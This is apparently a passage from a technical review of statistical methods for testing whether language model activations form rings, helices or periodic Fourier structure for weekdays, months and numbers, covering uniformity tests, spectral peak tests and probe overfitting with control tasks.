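| Rao | Several tight clusters | Below 0.001 |

Only Rao's test rejects uniformity, even though the clusters have no scatter at all.

When researchers expect a known number of evenly spaced clusters, Landler and colleagues recommend multiplying every angle by that number before running the Rayleigh test. Multiplying by seven turns the 51.4° between neighbouring days into a full circle, so all seven clusters coincide and R rises to 1. Researchers can use this to check whether activations bunch at seven angles or fill the ring evenly, provided they choose the number in advance.

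Multiplying the angles also magnifies their scatter. Gupta and colleagues found a scatter of 0.65 of a radius in web text. It fell to 0.23 when they put all seven days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. If the scatter is equal in all directions and the days are evenly spaced, R for the multiplied angles would be about 0.02 before the subtraction and 0.5 after it. The seven clusters could therefore be undetectable or obvious, depending on whether the researchers removed the effect of context.

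### Uniform angles are not a ring

A uniformity test on the angles in a PCA plot does not provide evidence about whether the activations form a circle. A low p-value means that the activations favour some directions, which an evenly spaced ring with equally common labels would not do. A high p-value is only a failure to reject uniformity, and NCSS's *Circular Data Analysis* warns against concluding from it that the angles are uniform. Even uniform angles would provide no information about the radius.

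A round Gaussian blob has no hole in the middle, but its angles are uniform because its density depends only on the radius. In an oval blob, the angles cluster at both ends of the long axis, but these ends are opposite each other, so R is still zero on average. Rescaling the axes to equal variance makes the angles uniform again. *A Robust Test for Elliptical Symmetry* (2020) uses this to turn a test for elliptical distributions into a test for uniform directions.

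Seven evenly spaced clusters also give R = 0, whatever order the days are in. An open arc can pass as well. If we put 12 activations per day on the half-circle arc from the first section and measure angles from their mean, which lies inside the bend, the days run from −28° to 208°, with R = 0.16 and p = 0.13.

PCA's centring helps hide the arc because it makes the vectors from the centre to the points sum to zero. If these vectors all have the same length, R is exactly zero, however the points are arranged.

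The arc leaves a gap of 124° between Sunday and Monday. *Learning with Hyperspherical Uniformity* (2021) describes a "range test" based on the largest gap, but seven class means are too few for this test to work. More than half of all sets of seven random angles have a gap of at least 124°.

Uniformity tests are appropriate for testing whether something has a preferred direction. Berens used them on three neurons in a monkey's visual cortex and found that each responded more strongly to some orientations of a striped pattern than to others. Researchers could similarly test whether a neuron in a language model responds more strongly to one part of the week.

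### An empty centre

Unlike a blob, a ring has a hole in the middle. Psychologists have long had to look for such holes because they use "circumplex" models, which arrange personality traits or emotions around a circle. Acton and Revelle (2004), in *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, noted that the most common method was an "eyeball test", in which researchers plotted the traits and looked for a circle. They simulated 384 datasets to evaluate ten numerical alternatives.

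One statistic for radii divides their standard deviation by their mean. The ratio is 0 for a perfect circle and 0.52 for a round Gaussian blob of any size. A ring of weekdays with round scatter as large as Gupta and colleagues measured would have a ratio of about 0.38 in raw web text and 0.16 after they subtracted the effect of context.

To get a p-value, researchers can simulate many Gaussian datasets with the same mean and covariance as the activations in the plane, then count how often the ratio is as low as in the real data. They should first rescale the two axes to equal variance, both in the real data and in each simulation, because otherwise an elliptical ring gets a worse score than a circular one.

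A low ratio rules out a Gaussian blob, but Acton and Revelle point out that it doesn't establish a circumplex, because tight clusters at equal distances from the centre also have a constant radius. In their simulations, the ratio distinguished circles from ellipses but not evenly spread traits from clusters.

The radius must also be measured in the plane, not in the full activation space. In 1,000 dimensions, a Gaussian blob has a ratio of only about 0.02, because nearly all its points are almost equally far from the centre. Activations with nearly constant length in the full space are therefore not evidence of a ring.

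Published cutoffs are unlikely to apply to the seven days of the week, because they depend on the number of items. Acton and Revelle simulated 64 or 128 traits, and one of their other criteria is the variance of the gaps between neighbouring angles. According to the documentation for circumplex, a software package for this kind of data, clusters become very unlikely when this variance is below 0.01 with that many traits, or below 0.35 with eight. It's safer to run new simulations for seven days.

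### Matching angles to labels

On a ring of weekdays, the angles should also match the days. If Monday is day 0, day k has a label angle of 360k/7 degrees, and we can measure how well the activations' angles correlate with these label angles.

The circular correlation coefficient in Berens's toolbox works much like an ordinary correlation, but uses the sine of each angle's difference from the mean direction. If the labels are days of the week and every day is equally common, the labels have no mean direction. A computer will usually still return one, determined by rounding errors, so a perfect ring could score anything from −1 to 1.

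A simple alternative is to subtract each label angle from the activation's angle and compute R for the differences. If the ring runs in calendar order, all the differences are the same and R = 1, wherever Monday is on the ring. Since the ring could run clockwise or anticlockwise, we repeat the calculation with the label angles reversed and keep the larger R.

Labeling the days of the week with the numbers 0 to 6 would be a mistake, because it puts Sunday and Monday at opposite extremes. With these labels, a perfect ring of seven days scores only 0.81 on the correlation between angles and ordinary numbers in Berens's toolbox.

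However, a high circular correlation doesn't show that the ring closes. The half-circle arc scores 0.94 on the measure based on differences.

### An exact test of cyclic order

The simplest test of order uses only the sequence in which the seven class means appear around the centre. If the order were random, they would appear in calendar order, in either direction, with probability 1/360, the same as for the shortest closed tour in the first section. For twelve months, the probability is 2/11! = 1/19,958,400.

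This test orders the points by their angles in a plane, whereas the tour uses distances in the full space. The odds are valid only if the plane was chosen without using the calendar, so they don't apply when someone finds the plane by training a probe on the calendar.

This test is all-or-nothing, so a ring with two neighbouring days swapped fails it. Psychologists use a less strict test that Hubert and Arabie proposed in 1987, and *RANDALL* (1997) describes a program that runs it. For weekdays, the hypothesis is that days one step apart are closer together than days two steps apart, which are closer than days three steps apart. There are seven pairs of days at each separation, so this gives 3 × 49 = 147 predictions about which of two distances is smaller. The p-value is the share of the 5,040 possible assignments of names that satisfy at least as many predictions as the real assignment.

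Hutchinson and Myors (2001) criticised this test in *Testing Holland's Hexagon* because it compares one circular order only with other circular orders, so data from a completely different kind of model can score very highly. They were writing about a theory that arranges six types of vocational interest in a hexagon, but the objection applies equally to weekdays.

An open arc can pass the exact test. If a curve always bends the same way, the centre of the plot lies inside the bend, and the angles of the points around that centre follow their order along the curve. Even seven days arranged in a shallow arch pass with p = 1/360, and the horseshoes that PCA produces from ordered data would pass for the same reason. On the half-circle arc, 119 of the 147 predictions about distances are also correct.

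### Prompts that share a template

The Rayleigh formula assumes that the n angles are independent, but researchers usually make their prompts by putting different days into the same few sentences. "On Monday, she missed her train" and "On Tuesday, she missed her train" share most of their words, so their activations shift together. Different sentences about Monday are also related, because their angles all depend on where the model represents Monday.

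Treating repeated measurements of the same day as independent can make a random arrangement look highly significant. Suppose a model represents the days as seven tight clusters, evenly spaced around a circle in random order, and we measure 12 sentences for each day. With only seven positions, R for the differences between activation angles and label angles is typically about 0.41. The Rayleigh formula with n = 84 then gives a p-value below one in a million.

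A permutation test doesn't need the formula, but it is valid only if the shuffle matches the null hypothesis. Shuffling all 84 labels freely, or separately within each template, tests whether the day affects the activation at all. Seven distinct clusters in a random order would usually give a small p-value on that test too. To test for calendar order, each permutation has to shuffle the seven names and apply the same shuffle to every template. The p-value then can't be smaller than 1/360, however many templates are used.

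Researchers can resample whole templates to measure how much a result depends on the choice of sentences. Gupta and colleagues did this in their experiment on clock times, where they combined 12 sentence openings with seven days to make 84 prompts. They used a bootstrap, drawing 12 openings at random with replacement and including all seven prompts each time an opening was drawn. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the variation in the results to calculate 95 percent confidence intervals.

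For a supposed ring, each repetition should also recompute the class means and the plane, because both depend on the sentences. With only twelve templates as groups, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow.

It also helps to choose the plane with one set of prompts and measure the angles and radii on another. Related prompts should stay in the same set, because otherwise the second set is not fully independent of the first. In their study of web text, Gupta and colleagues fitted the weekday plane to about a third of the excerpts and analysed the rest, with no document contributing to both sets.

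## Fourier spectra over ordered labels

A Fourier spectrum splits the variation in activations, taken in label order, into waves of different periods. It uses every dimension of the activations and doesn't need the plane in which most of the tests in the previous section measure angles. Researchers have mostly applied it to whole numbers, because a model can have tokens for a thousand consecutive numbers, while there are only seven days of the week and twelve months.

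### From embeddings to a spectrum

A token's embedding is the vector that a network looks up for it before processing any context. Llama 3 has a single token for each integer from 0 to 999, which gives a sequence of N = 1,000 embeddings, e(0) to e(999). The discrete Fourier transform compares this sequence with waves that fit into it a whole number of times. For a wave that completes k cycles, the frequency is ν = k/N, the period is N/k, and

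F_ν = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn).

The complex exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine. For each coordinate of the embeddings, we multiply its 1,000 values by the cosine at frequency ν and add up the products, then do the same with the sine. We square the two sums, add the squares and divide by N to get the coordinate's power at ν. Adding up the power over all coordinates gives ‖F_ν‖², and the spectrum is a plot of this total against frequency.

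Rotating the activation space leaves the summed power unchanged, so the choice of coordinates doesn't matter. With the constant term excluded, each frequency's share of the power equals its share of the variance. Karkada and colleagues prove that the principal components on a perfectly symmetric ring are Fourier waves, so in that case the spectrum contains the same information as the list of PCA variances.

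Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, computed the spectrum for the numbers 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL and found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Other pre-trained models had similar peaks. They then fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.7 percent accuracy. They found the same periods in the scores that its later layers gave to possible answers.

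Zhou and colleagues tested whether the waves mattered by filtering them out of the layers' outputs. Removing waves with periods longer than about 10 from the MLP layers, which process each token separately, cut accuracy to 36 percent. The model then made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but usually got the last digit right. Removing the shorter-period waves from the attention layers, which move information between tokens, cut accuracy to 78 percent and caused errors of less than 6. They concluded that the model uses long-period waves to estimate the size of the answer and short-period waves to determine its last digit.

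The peaks came from pre-training on ordinary text. A GPT-2-XL trained only on addition had no peaks and reached 94.4 percent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached 54 percent accuracy when trained from scratch, but 100 percent when it started with pre-trained embeddings.

### Harmonics and leakage

Peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 can all come from a single feature. Any pattern that repeats every ten numbers is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, which are its harmonics. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for multiples of ten and 0 for all other numbers. Its spectrum has five spikes of equal height, one at each of these periods. If the ten last digits were instead evenly spaced in order around a flat circle, the spectrum would have a single spike, at period 10.

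Vaughan (2004) points out in *A simple test for periodic signals in red noise* that spreading a pattern over several harmonics also makes each spike smaller and harder to detect. If the period is chosen in advance, one can instead fold the data. For a period of ten, this means averaging all the embeddings that share a last digit and testing whether the ten averages differ.

Leakage is a separate problem, which affects periods that don't divide the range evenly. A wave of period 7 completes 142.86 cycles in 1,000 numbers, so most of its power appears at 143 cycles and the rest leaks into other frequencies. In the worst case, when the wave's frequency is halfway between two frequencies in the spectrum, the largest peak has only about 41 percent of the power. Periods 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000 evenly but not 521. Zhou and colleagues used 521 numbers, so they chose waves that repeat every 520.

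### Too few periods for days and months

Seven labels allow only three periods, of 7, 3.5 and 2⅓ days. Twelve months allow six, of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2 months. A peak at period 7 can't show that the representation repeats every week, because the data contain only one week. It means that the activations go through one slow cycle between Monday and Sunday, which is also true of shapes that don't close. These are the shares of power for the shapes from earlier sections:

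| Shape | 7 days | 3.5 days | 2⅓ days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ring | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Open arc (half-circle) | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| Straight line | 66% | 20% | 13% |
| Closed random walk | 66% | 20% | 13% |
| Equidistant clusters | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The straight line and the closed random walk have identical spectra, although one has two distant ends and the other returns to its start. The spectrum depends only on the average squared distance between days one, two or three places apart, counted around the week, so the line's long gap between Sunday and Monday is averaged with six short ones. A spectrum can therefore help rule out unordered clusters, but it can't be used to test whether the ends meet.

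### Fisher's test for one peak

With a thousand numbers, there are many more periods to examine, and some will have high power by chance. Ronald Fisher published an exact test for the highest peak in 1929. As Schmidtke and Vetter (2024), in *Testing for unspecified periodicities in binary time series*, describe it, the statistic is the largest power divided by the total:

g = max I(ω_j) / Σ I(ω_m), with j and m running from 1 to q = ⌊(N − 1)/2⌋.

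Here I(ω_j) is one coordinate's power when the wave completes j cycles. Only half the frequencies count, because for real data the other half are mirror images. The null hypothesis is white noise, meaning that the N values are independent draws from the same normal distribution. Under that hypothesis,

P(g ≥ x) = Σ (−1)^(j+1) C(q, j) (1 − jx)^(q−1),

where j starts at 1, C(q, j) is the number of ways to choose j frequencies out of q, and the sum includes only terms with jx below 1. The first term is usually accurate enough, so the threshold at significance level α is the solution of q(1 − x)^(q−1) = α.

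For 1,000 integers, q is 499. Setting 499(1 − x)^498 = 0.05 gives x = 0.0183, so a single peak needs about 1.8 percent of the coordinate's total power to be significant, which is nine times the average share. This threshold already accounts for searching all 499 frequencies. A significant peak can still be a minor part of the data, since the other 98 percent of the variance may be unrelated to it. With seven days, one frequency would need 87 percent of the power, and with twelve months it would need 68 percent.

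The test omits period 2, which is one of the periods of most interest for numbers. At that period the sine is zero at every whole number, so only the cosine contributes and the power has a different distribution. But a wave of period 2 is a difference between even and odd numbers, so an ordinary t-test can compare the means of the two groups.

Fisher's test is also less sensitive when there are several real periods, because each one adds to the denominator. *Discrete Fourier Transform Approximations Based on the Cooley-Tukey Radix-2 Algorithm* (2024) describes an extension by Whittle that removes the largest peak from the total before testing the second largest. Siegel's test sums the amounts by which peaks exceed a lower threshold. Królak's *Searching data for periodic signals* cites simulations in which Siegel's test was almost as powerful as Fisher's for one period and much more powerful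 for two or three.

The threshold of 1.8 percent applies to one coordinate. If 1,000 coordinates of pure noise were tested separately, about 50 would pass. Summing the power across coordinates before testing averages out the noise. If the coordinates were independent, a peak just 12 percent above the average would then be significant. Real coordinates are correlated, so shuffling whole embeddings among the numbers gives a safer threshold because it preserves those correlations.

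### Why smooth embeddings fail the test

White noise is a poor null hypothesis for activations over numbers. A model is likely to represent 500 more like 501 than like 900, and such smooth sequences have most of their power at low frequencies. For example, if a coordinate increases linearly over the numbers 0 to 999, the lowest frequency has about 61 percent of the power. The share at frequency k falls as 1/k², so the five lowest frequencies all exceed Fisher's threshold. The test correctly rejects white noise, but the coordinate is not periodic.

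Smoothness can also hide a real period. Suppose slow waves have 90 percent of a coordinate's power and a wave of period 10 has 1 percent. The period-10 wave then has about 50 times the average power of the remaining frequencies, but it falls short of the threshold of 1.8 percent of total power.

The simplest remedy is detrending: subtracting a fitted line or curve from each coordinate before computing the spectrum. This removes the slowest waves but leaves the next slowest, which can then look like a peak. *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* (Brookshire, 2022) shows this in simulated data with no rhythm.

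A better null hypothesis is red noise, which is random but has more power at low frequencies. In one common model, AR(1), each value is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus new noise. Researchers fit this model to the data, simulate many sequences from it and check how often their spectra have peaks as high as those in the data. *Transcriptome and Proteome Dynamics of a Light-Dark Synchronized Bacterial Cell Cycle* describes this procedure for finding 24-hour cycles in gene activity, with 1,000 simulated sequences per gene.

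Brookshire compared the AR(1) method with shuffling in a dispute about whether human attention switches rhythmically several times a second. In 1,000 simulated experiments based on random walks, two published methods that shuffle the data in time found a rhythm in 46 and 84 percent of the experiments, while the AR(1) method found one in 4 percent. When Brookshire reanalysed published data with methods that allow for red noise, the evidence for rhythms disappeared.

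To look for periodic X-rays from galaxies, Vaughan fits a straight line to the logarithm of power against the logarithm of frequency, leaving out the frequency under test. If the line were known exactly, a peak among 499 tested frequencies would have to be about 9.2 times as high as the line to be significant at the 5 percent level. Because the line is an estimate, the threshold is somewhat higher. In one of Vaughan's examples, allowing for that uncertainty reduced the confidence in a peak from 98.7 to 95.4 percent.

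Another method, used by Królak, compares each peak only with its neighbours by splitting the spectrum into blocks and dividing each power by its block's average. With 500 frequencies in ten blocks of 50, the formula gives a threshold of about 8.5 times the block's average. This method assumes that the background is nearly flat within each block, which is reasonable around period 10, far from the slow waves, but not at the low end of the spectrum.

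Permuting the labels helps only if the shuffle preserves the smoothness. Shuffling all 1,000 numbers destroys every kind of order, so it has the same problem as assuming white noise. Shuffling only within each decade (370 to 379, for example) keeps the slow changes and destroys any pattern in the last digit. A rising straight line would still give a false positive, because the number ending in 9 is always the highest in its decade. Detrending therefore has to come first.

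None of these methods works well for the slowest waves. Vaughan's thresholds were inaccurate for about the five lowest frequencies, and neither of Brookshire's methods reliably detected real oscillations near the lowest frequency the simulated experiments could resolve. Testing for a single cycle over the whole range, such as one spanning the weekdays or the years of a century, requires other kinds of evidence.

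### Spikes without readable digits

The spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 are real and far from the slow waves, but they can arise without a model. Fu and colleagues, whose LSTM result appeared in the first section, found them in all eleven pre-trained models and sets of word embeddings they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, the non-transformer Mamba and the older GloVe word embeddings. When they replaced each number's embedding with the frequency of its token in the training text, the resulting sequence had the same spikes. People presumably write round numbers more often than others, and the earlier example of multiples of ten shows that this alone would produce spikes at 2, 5 and 10.

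Fu and colleagues then asked when a linear classifier can read n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from the embedding. For T = 10, this is the last digit. They group the numbers by remainder and add up the power at every harmonic of T:

Φ_T = Σ ‖F_(ℓ/T)‖², for ℓ from 1 to T − 1.

Averaging the embeddings in each group preserves waves that repeat every T numbers and cancels the rest. As a result, the variance between the group means is exactly Φ_T/N, and the variance within the groups is the power at all other non-zero frequencies divided by N. (This requires T to divide N.)

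A large spike may therefore be useless. For 1,000 numbers and T = 10, the variance between groups comes from 9 frequencies and the variance within groups from the other 990. Even if each of the 9 harmonics has ten times the average power of the other frequencies, the variance between groups is only about 9 percent of the variance within groups.

Their theorem shows that if Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can classify n mod T better than chance. But Φ_T can be arbitrarily large while the best linear classifier does barely better than guessing, so a spike is necessary but not sufficient for accurate linear classification.

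The first part is slightly too strong. If the even numbers have embeddings −1, −1 and 2 and the odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2, both means and Φ₂ are zero, but a cut at zero classifies four of the six correctly. The claim does hold for logistic regression fitted to all the numbers, which is the type of probe the paper uses, because its best fit ignores the embedding when the means are equal.

To prove the second part, Fu and colleagues construct embeddings with just one dimension. If r is the remainder and m is the number of complete blocks of T below n, then

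e(n) = A·r + B·m.

They illustrate it with T = 10 and A = 5. When B = 0.03, the numbers 37, 47 and 38 lie at 35.09, 35.12 and 40.09. Numbers ending in 7 fall between 35 and 38 and those ending in 8 start at 40, so nine cuts separate the ten last digits perfectly. When B = 31, the same numbers lie at 128, 159 and 133, and the last digits are mixed along the whole line. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, and any long interval contains all ten digits about equally often, so its best accuracy is about 10.9 percent. Φ₁₀ is 206,250 in both cases, because B doesn't affect the differences between the group means.

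In this example, comparing the spike with its neighbours would have given some warning, because the ratio of its power to theirs falls from almost three million to about 2.6 while its height stays the same. Fu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this check is unreliable in real models.

### The same text, different geometry

They trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They compared classifiers for different T using Cohen's kappa, κ = (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T), given here as a percentage. The transformer scored 96 for T = 2 and 85 for T = 10. Gated DeltaNet, a newer type of recurrent network, scored 95 and 78. Despite its spikes, the LSTM stayed near zero for every T, as did the raw token frequencies.

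The difference lies in the directions in which the embeddings within a group vary. The spectrum adds up power over all dimensions, so it can't show whether the periodic signal lies in high-variance or low-variance directions. In the LSTM, the within-group variance was 8,569 times as large in the most variable direction as in the least. Fu and colleagues' bounds on the best possible separation along one direction differ by a factor of T − 1 times this ratio, or about 77,000 for the LSTM with T = 10. The size of the spike therefore provides almost no information about whether the digits are readable.

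Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, reduced the ratio to 1,048. The LSTM's scores then rose to 85 for T = 2 and 39 for T = 10. Making the original LSTM shallower had no such effect.

In another set of experiments, they kept the transformer and changed what it could learn from the text. All of these versions had nearly identical spikes:

| Change to training | κ for last digit |
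|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| No numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Runs of numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Every number resampled at random | About 0 |

In the last version, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers, so the model could learn only how common each number was. The spikes remained, but the last digit was no longer readable. Fu and colleagues therefore call spikes "a weak diagnostic". The other versions suggest that readable digits come from several sources, including the surrounding words and nearby numbers.

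Networks can also learn readable digits from arithmetic alone. Transformers trained only on nine-digit addition had clear spikes and nearly perfect scores for T = 2, 5 and 10. With three-digit addition, the spikes varied between runs and the scores stayed near chance. The difference comes from the tokenizer, which splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so each group of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000. When a sum fits into a single token, the network doesn't need modular arithmetic. The periods also depend on the numeral system. Training on base-15 addition gave readable remainders for T = 3, 5 and 15.

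### What remains of the earlier finding

These results make spikes weaker evidence of useful structure, but they don't overturn Zhou and colleagues' conclusion about GPT-2-XL. The later paper reports that a linear classifier can recover the last digit from GPT-2-XL's original embeddings with a κ of 99.4. Zhou and colleagues also had the filtering experiments, which are better evidence that the model uses the waves than the spectrum is.

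Comparisons between models need the same caution. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, ranked the frequencies in the number embeddings of eight models and found the same top 63 in all of them. They took this as evidence that different models learn the same trigonometric features. But models trained on similar text would share spikes just because of how often each number appears in that text, and any two straight lines also share the same top 63, the 63 lowest frequencies. Their control used random word pieces, which have no natural order, so it can't rule out either explanation. Their stronger evidence is that probes could read the value of a number from activations in ordinary sentences, with over 90 percent accuracy in most cases.

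## Periodic probes and how they overfit

A spectrum shows whether activations vary periodically with a label, but not whether the label can be predicted from a single activation. To test that, researchers train a probe, a small model that makes this prediction. For a cyclic concept such as days of the week or months of the year, the probe predicts a position on a circle. With only seven or twelve labels to fit, it can find a circle in activations that don't contain one.

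### The circular probe and the Fourier probe

Engels and colleagues trained their circular probe on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Seven days and seven durations gave 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months and twelve durations gave 144 month prompts. They took the activation x at the name of the day or month and kept only its top five principal components, to limit overfitting. The target for day k is

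circle(k) = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7),

and the probe is the 2-by-5 matrix P that minimises

Σ ‖P W x − circle(k)‖²,

where W projects onto the five components and the sum runs over prompts. This is ordinary least-squares regression, done once for the cosine and once for the sine.

A Fourier probe predicts the sine and cosine of a number, for a chosen period T, from a model's activations. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B additions such as "a+b=". For every whole period T up to 150, they trained one probe to predict sin(2π(a + b)/T) and another to predict cos(2π(a + b)/T). Each prediction is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the activation, plus a constant.

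The usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the target's mean. For a circle, the score is the average of the R² values for the cosine and the sine.

### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted the relationship in the other direction, predicting the activation from the number. For each a from 0 to 99, they computed

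B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, then used regression to find the matrix C for which C·B(a) best matched the activation's top 100 principal components. With a single period, this curve is a helix, because a point moves round a circle while advancing along a line. They chose the first three periods from peaks in the spectrum of GPT-J, an older language model, and the fourth partly because we count in base 10.

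To score the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted one for a, and measured how much the model's score for the correct answer rose. These are the results at the best layer for each method:

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Top 9 components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
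| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

The polynomial has nine terms, from a to a⁹. The helix also has nine, but one of them, sin(πa), is zero for every whole number. The helix clearly performs best on addition and subtraction, but it only matches the polynomial on division, and it does worse than plain principal components on division and multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models may use additional structure for other tasks.

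They also checked for overfitting. A helix fitted to 80 percent of the numbers still beat the principal components on the other 20 percent, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had almost no effect.

These checks support the short periods better than the period of 100. A smooth polynomial can't follow the last digit, so it would fit worse than waves of period 2, 5 and 10 even if the period-100 circle were actually an open arc. Over the numbers 0 to 99, a wave of period 100 completes a single cycle, and its sine has a correlation of −0.78 with the number itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a period-100 helix to the numbers that don't end in 3, then projected the rest onto it. The number 93 landed between 89 and 95, as it would on any smooth curve. Replacing only the period-100 terms with a² and a³ would test the period of 100 more directly.

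### Reading numbers the probe has never seen

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, trained probes to identify the exact number from 0 to 999 that an embedding represents. Each number has only one embedding, so an ordinary classifier could never learn a number left out of its training data. They therefore gave every number a code made from sine and cosine waves. The probe maps an embedding into the same space as the codes and outputs the number whose code matches best. Since the waves are defined for all numbers, the probe can output one that was not in its training data.

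Each of 20 groups of numbers was tested with a probe trained on the other 19. The sinusoidal probe beat probes based on a straight line, an exponential curve and binary digits, and was nearly perfect for most models. In the smallest Llama 3 model, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The probe's accuracy was zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, so its flexibility can't explain its success.

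Comparing the sinusoidal code with a straight line and a binary code gives weaker evidence that the embeddings consist of sine waves, because both alternatives are much smaller than the sinusoidal code. The straight line uses one direction, and the binary code has only ten digits. A code made from decimal digits would be a closer comparison because it is also periodic.

A probe can also fit poorly when the information is present. The sinusoidal probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, yet the model got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong.

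Štefánik and colleagues extended this method so that the probe also learns the frequency, phase and amplitude of each wave. They used it to get the results for ordinary sentences described in the previous section, working with six models and again testing the probes on numbers held out from training. In a small Llama model, probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on ordinary sentences.

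### What a random circle scores

For days and months, a high R² can be close to what chance would give. Suppose there are n labels, each represented only by its mean activation. After centring, each principal component is a list of n numbers that sum to zero, and such lists form a space of n − 1 dimensions. A probe given q independent components can reproduce any target in the q-dimensional subspace they span, and R² is the share of the target's squared length that lies in that subspace.

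Now give each label the angle of another label, chosen at random, and call the shuffled list of cosines c. On average over all shuffles, every entry has the same square and every pair of entries has the same product. Since c adds up to zero, it has no preferred direction within the n − 1 dimensions. For any list u of length 1 that adds up to zero, the average of (u·c)² is therefore ‖c‖²/(n − 1). Adding this up over q perpendicular directions and dividing by ‖c‖² gives

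expected R² = q/(n − 1).

The same holds for the sines, and so for the whole circle. With five components, a randomly relabelled circle has an expected R² of 5/6 (0.83) for the days of the week and 5/11 (0.45) for the months.

The derivation assumes that the class means are independent in all q components, that every label counts equally, that the probe includes a constant or uses centred data, and that nobody used the order of the labels to choose the components. It does not depend on the shape of the activations. Scatter around the class means lowers the score and can make real probes fail. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the end of the prompt before layers 22 to 25, probably because the top five components in earlier layers mostly reflected other differences between prompts.

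For weekdays, a five-component probe misses only one of the six available dimensions, so R² can't fall below 0.5 in any order. If the missing direction is random, R² exceeds 0.95 about one time in five. More prompts don't solve this problem, because 49 prompts still contain only seven days. The standard correction for the number of predictors is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − 1 − q).

With n = 7, it reduces a score of 0.95 to 0.70. Statistical software would normally set n to the number of prompts, 49, and report 0.94.

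Using fewer components helps more. With two, the expected score for a random order of the days is 1/3. Engels and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary) to find a two-dimensional plane without using the calendar, then fitted a probe within that plane. At layer 8 of the model Mistral 7B, this probe was slightly worse than the five-component probe at steering the model's answers. When they used both probes unchanged at layer 6, the probe in the plane still worked, but the five-component probe had almost no effect. This suggests that the five-component probe had partly fitted details specific to layer 8.

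### Any order from the same clusters

Seven equidistant clusters are the extreme case, because a linear map can send them to the vertices of a heptagon in any order. A probe that uses all six of their dimensions has q = n − 1 and scores exactly 1 for every target.

Such clusters are a realistic alternative to a ring. *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) compares ways of training text embeddings to distinguish emotions. A conventional training objective put the emotions at right angles, which makes them equidistant. Forcing them into a ring left much less space between neighbours and reduced performance when there were many emotions. Training a model mainly to tell the days apart could likewise favour clusters.

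Fu and colleagues trained circular probes to read the last digit of a number from its embedding. The probes were right for 84 percent of test numbers in a network trained on nine-digit addition and 11 percent in one trained on three-digit addition. Chance is 10 percent. This is good evidence that numbers with the same last digit cluster in the first network. But all ten digits appeared in the training data, so ten tight clusters in no particular order could produce the same result. Refitting the probe with the digits in a different order around the circle would test whether their order matters.

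### Control tasks

Refitting a probe to random labels is a standard check in research on language models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They called this a control task and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

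For weekdays, the control task is to shuffle the seven angles among the days and refit the probe. The average score is then about q/(n − 1), which is 5/6 with five components, so even a perfect ring has a selectivity of only about 1/6. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) instead uses 1 − (real error / average error on shuffled targets). If the error is squared and we use its expected value under shuffling, this equals the adjusted R² above.

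*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions what a control task measures. Its new type of probe scored 74.48 percent on a control task that gave each word a random part of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore disputes the assumption that a representation can't encode random labels. If that assumption held, success on the control task would come entirely from the probe.

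That assumption fails for weekdays, because any representation that distinguishes the seven days contains enough information to look up a random angle for each. A high control score therefore means that success with calendar order is weak evidence about how the activations are arranged, not that the probe is too powerful.

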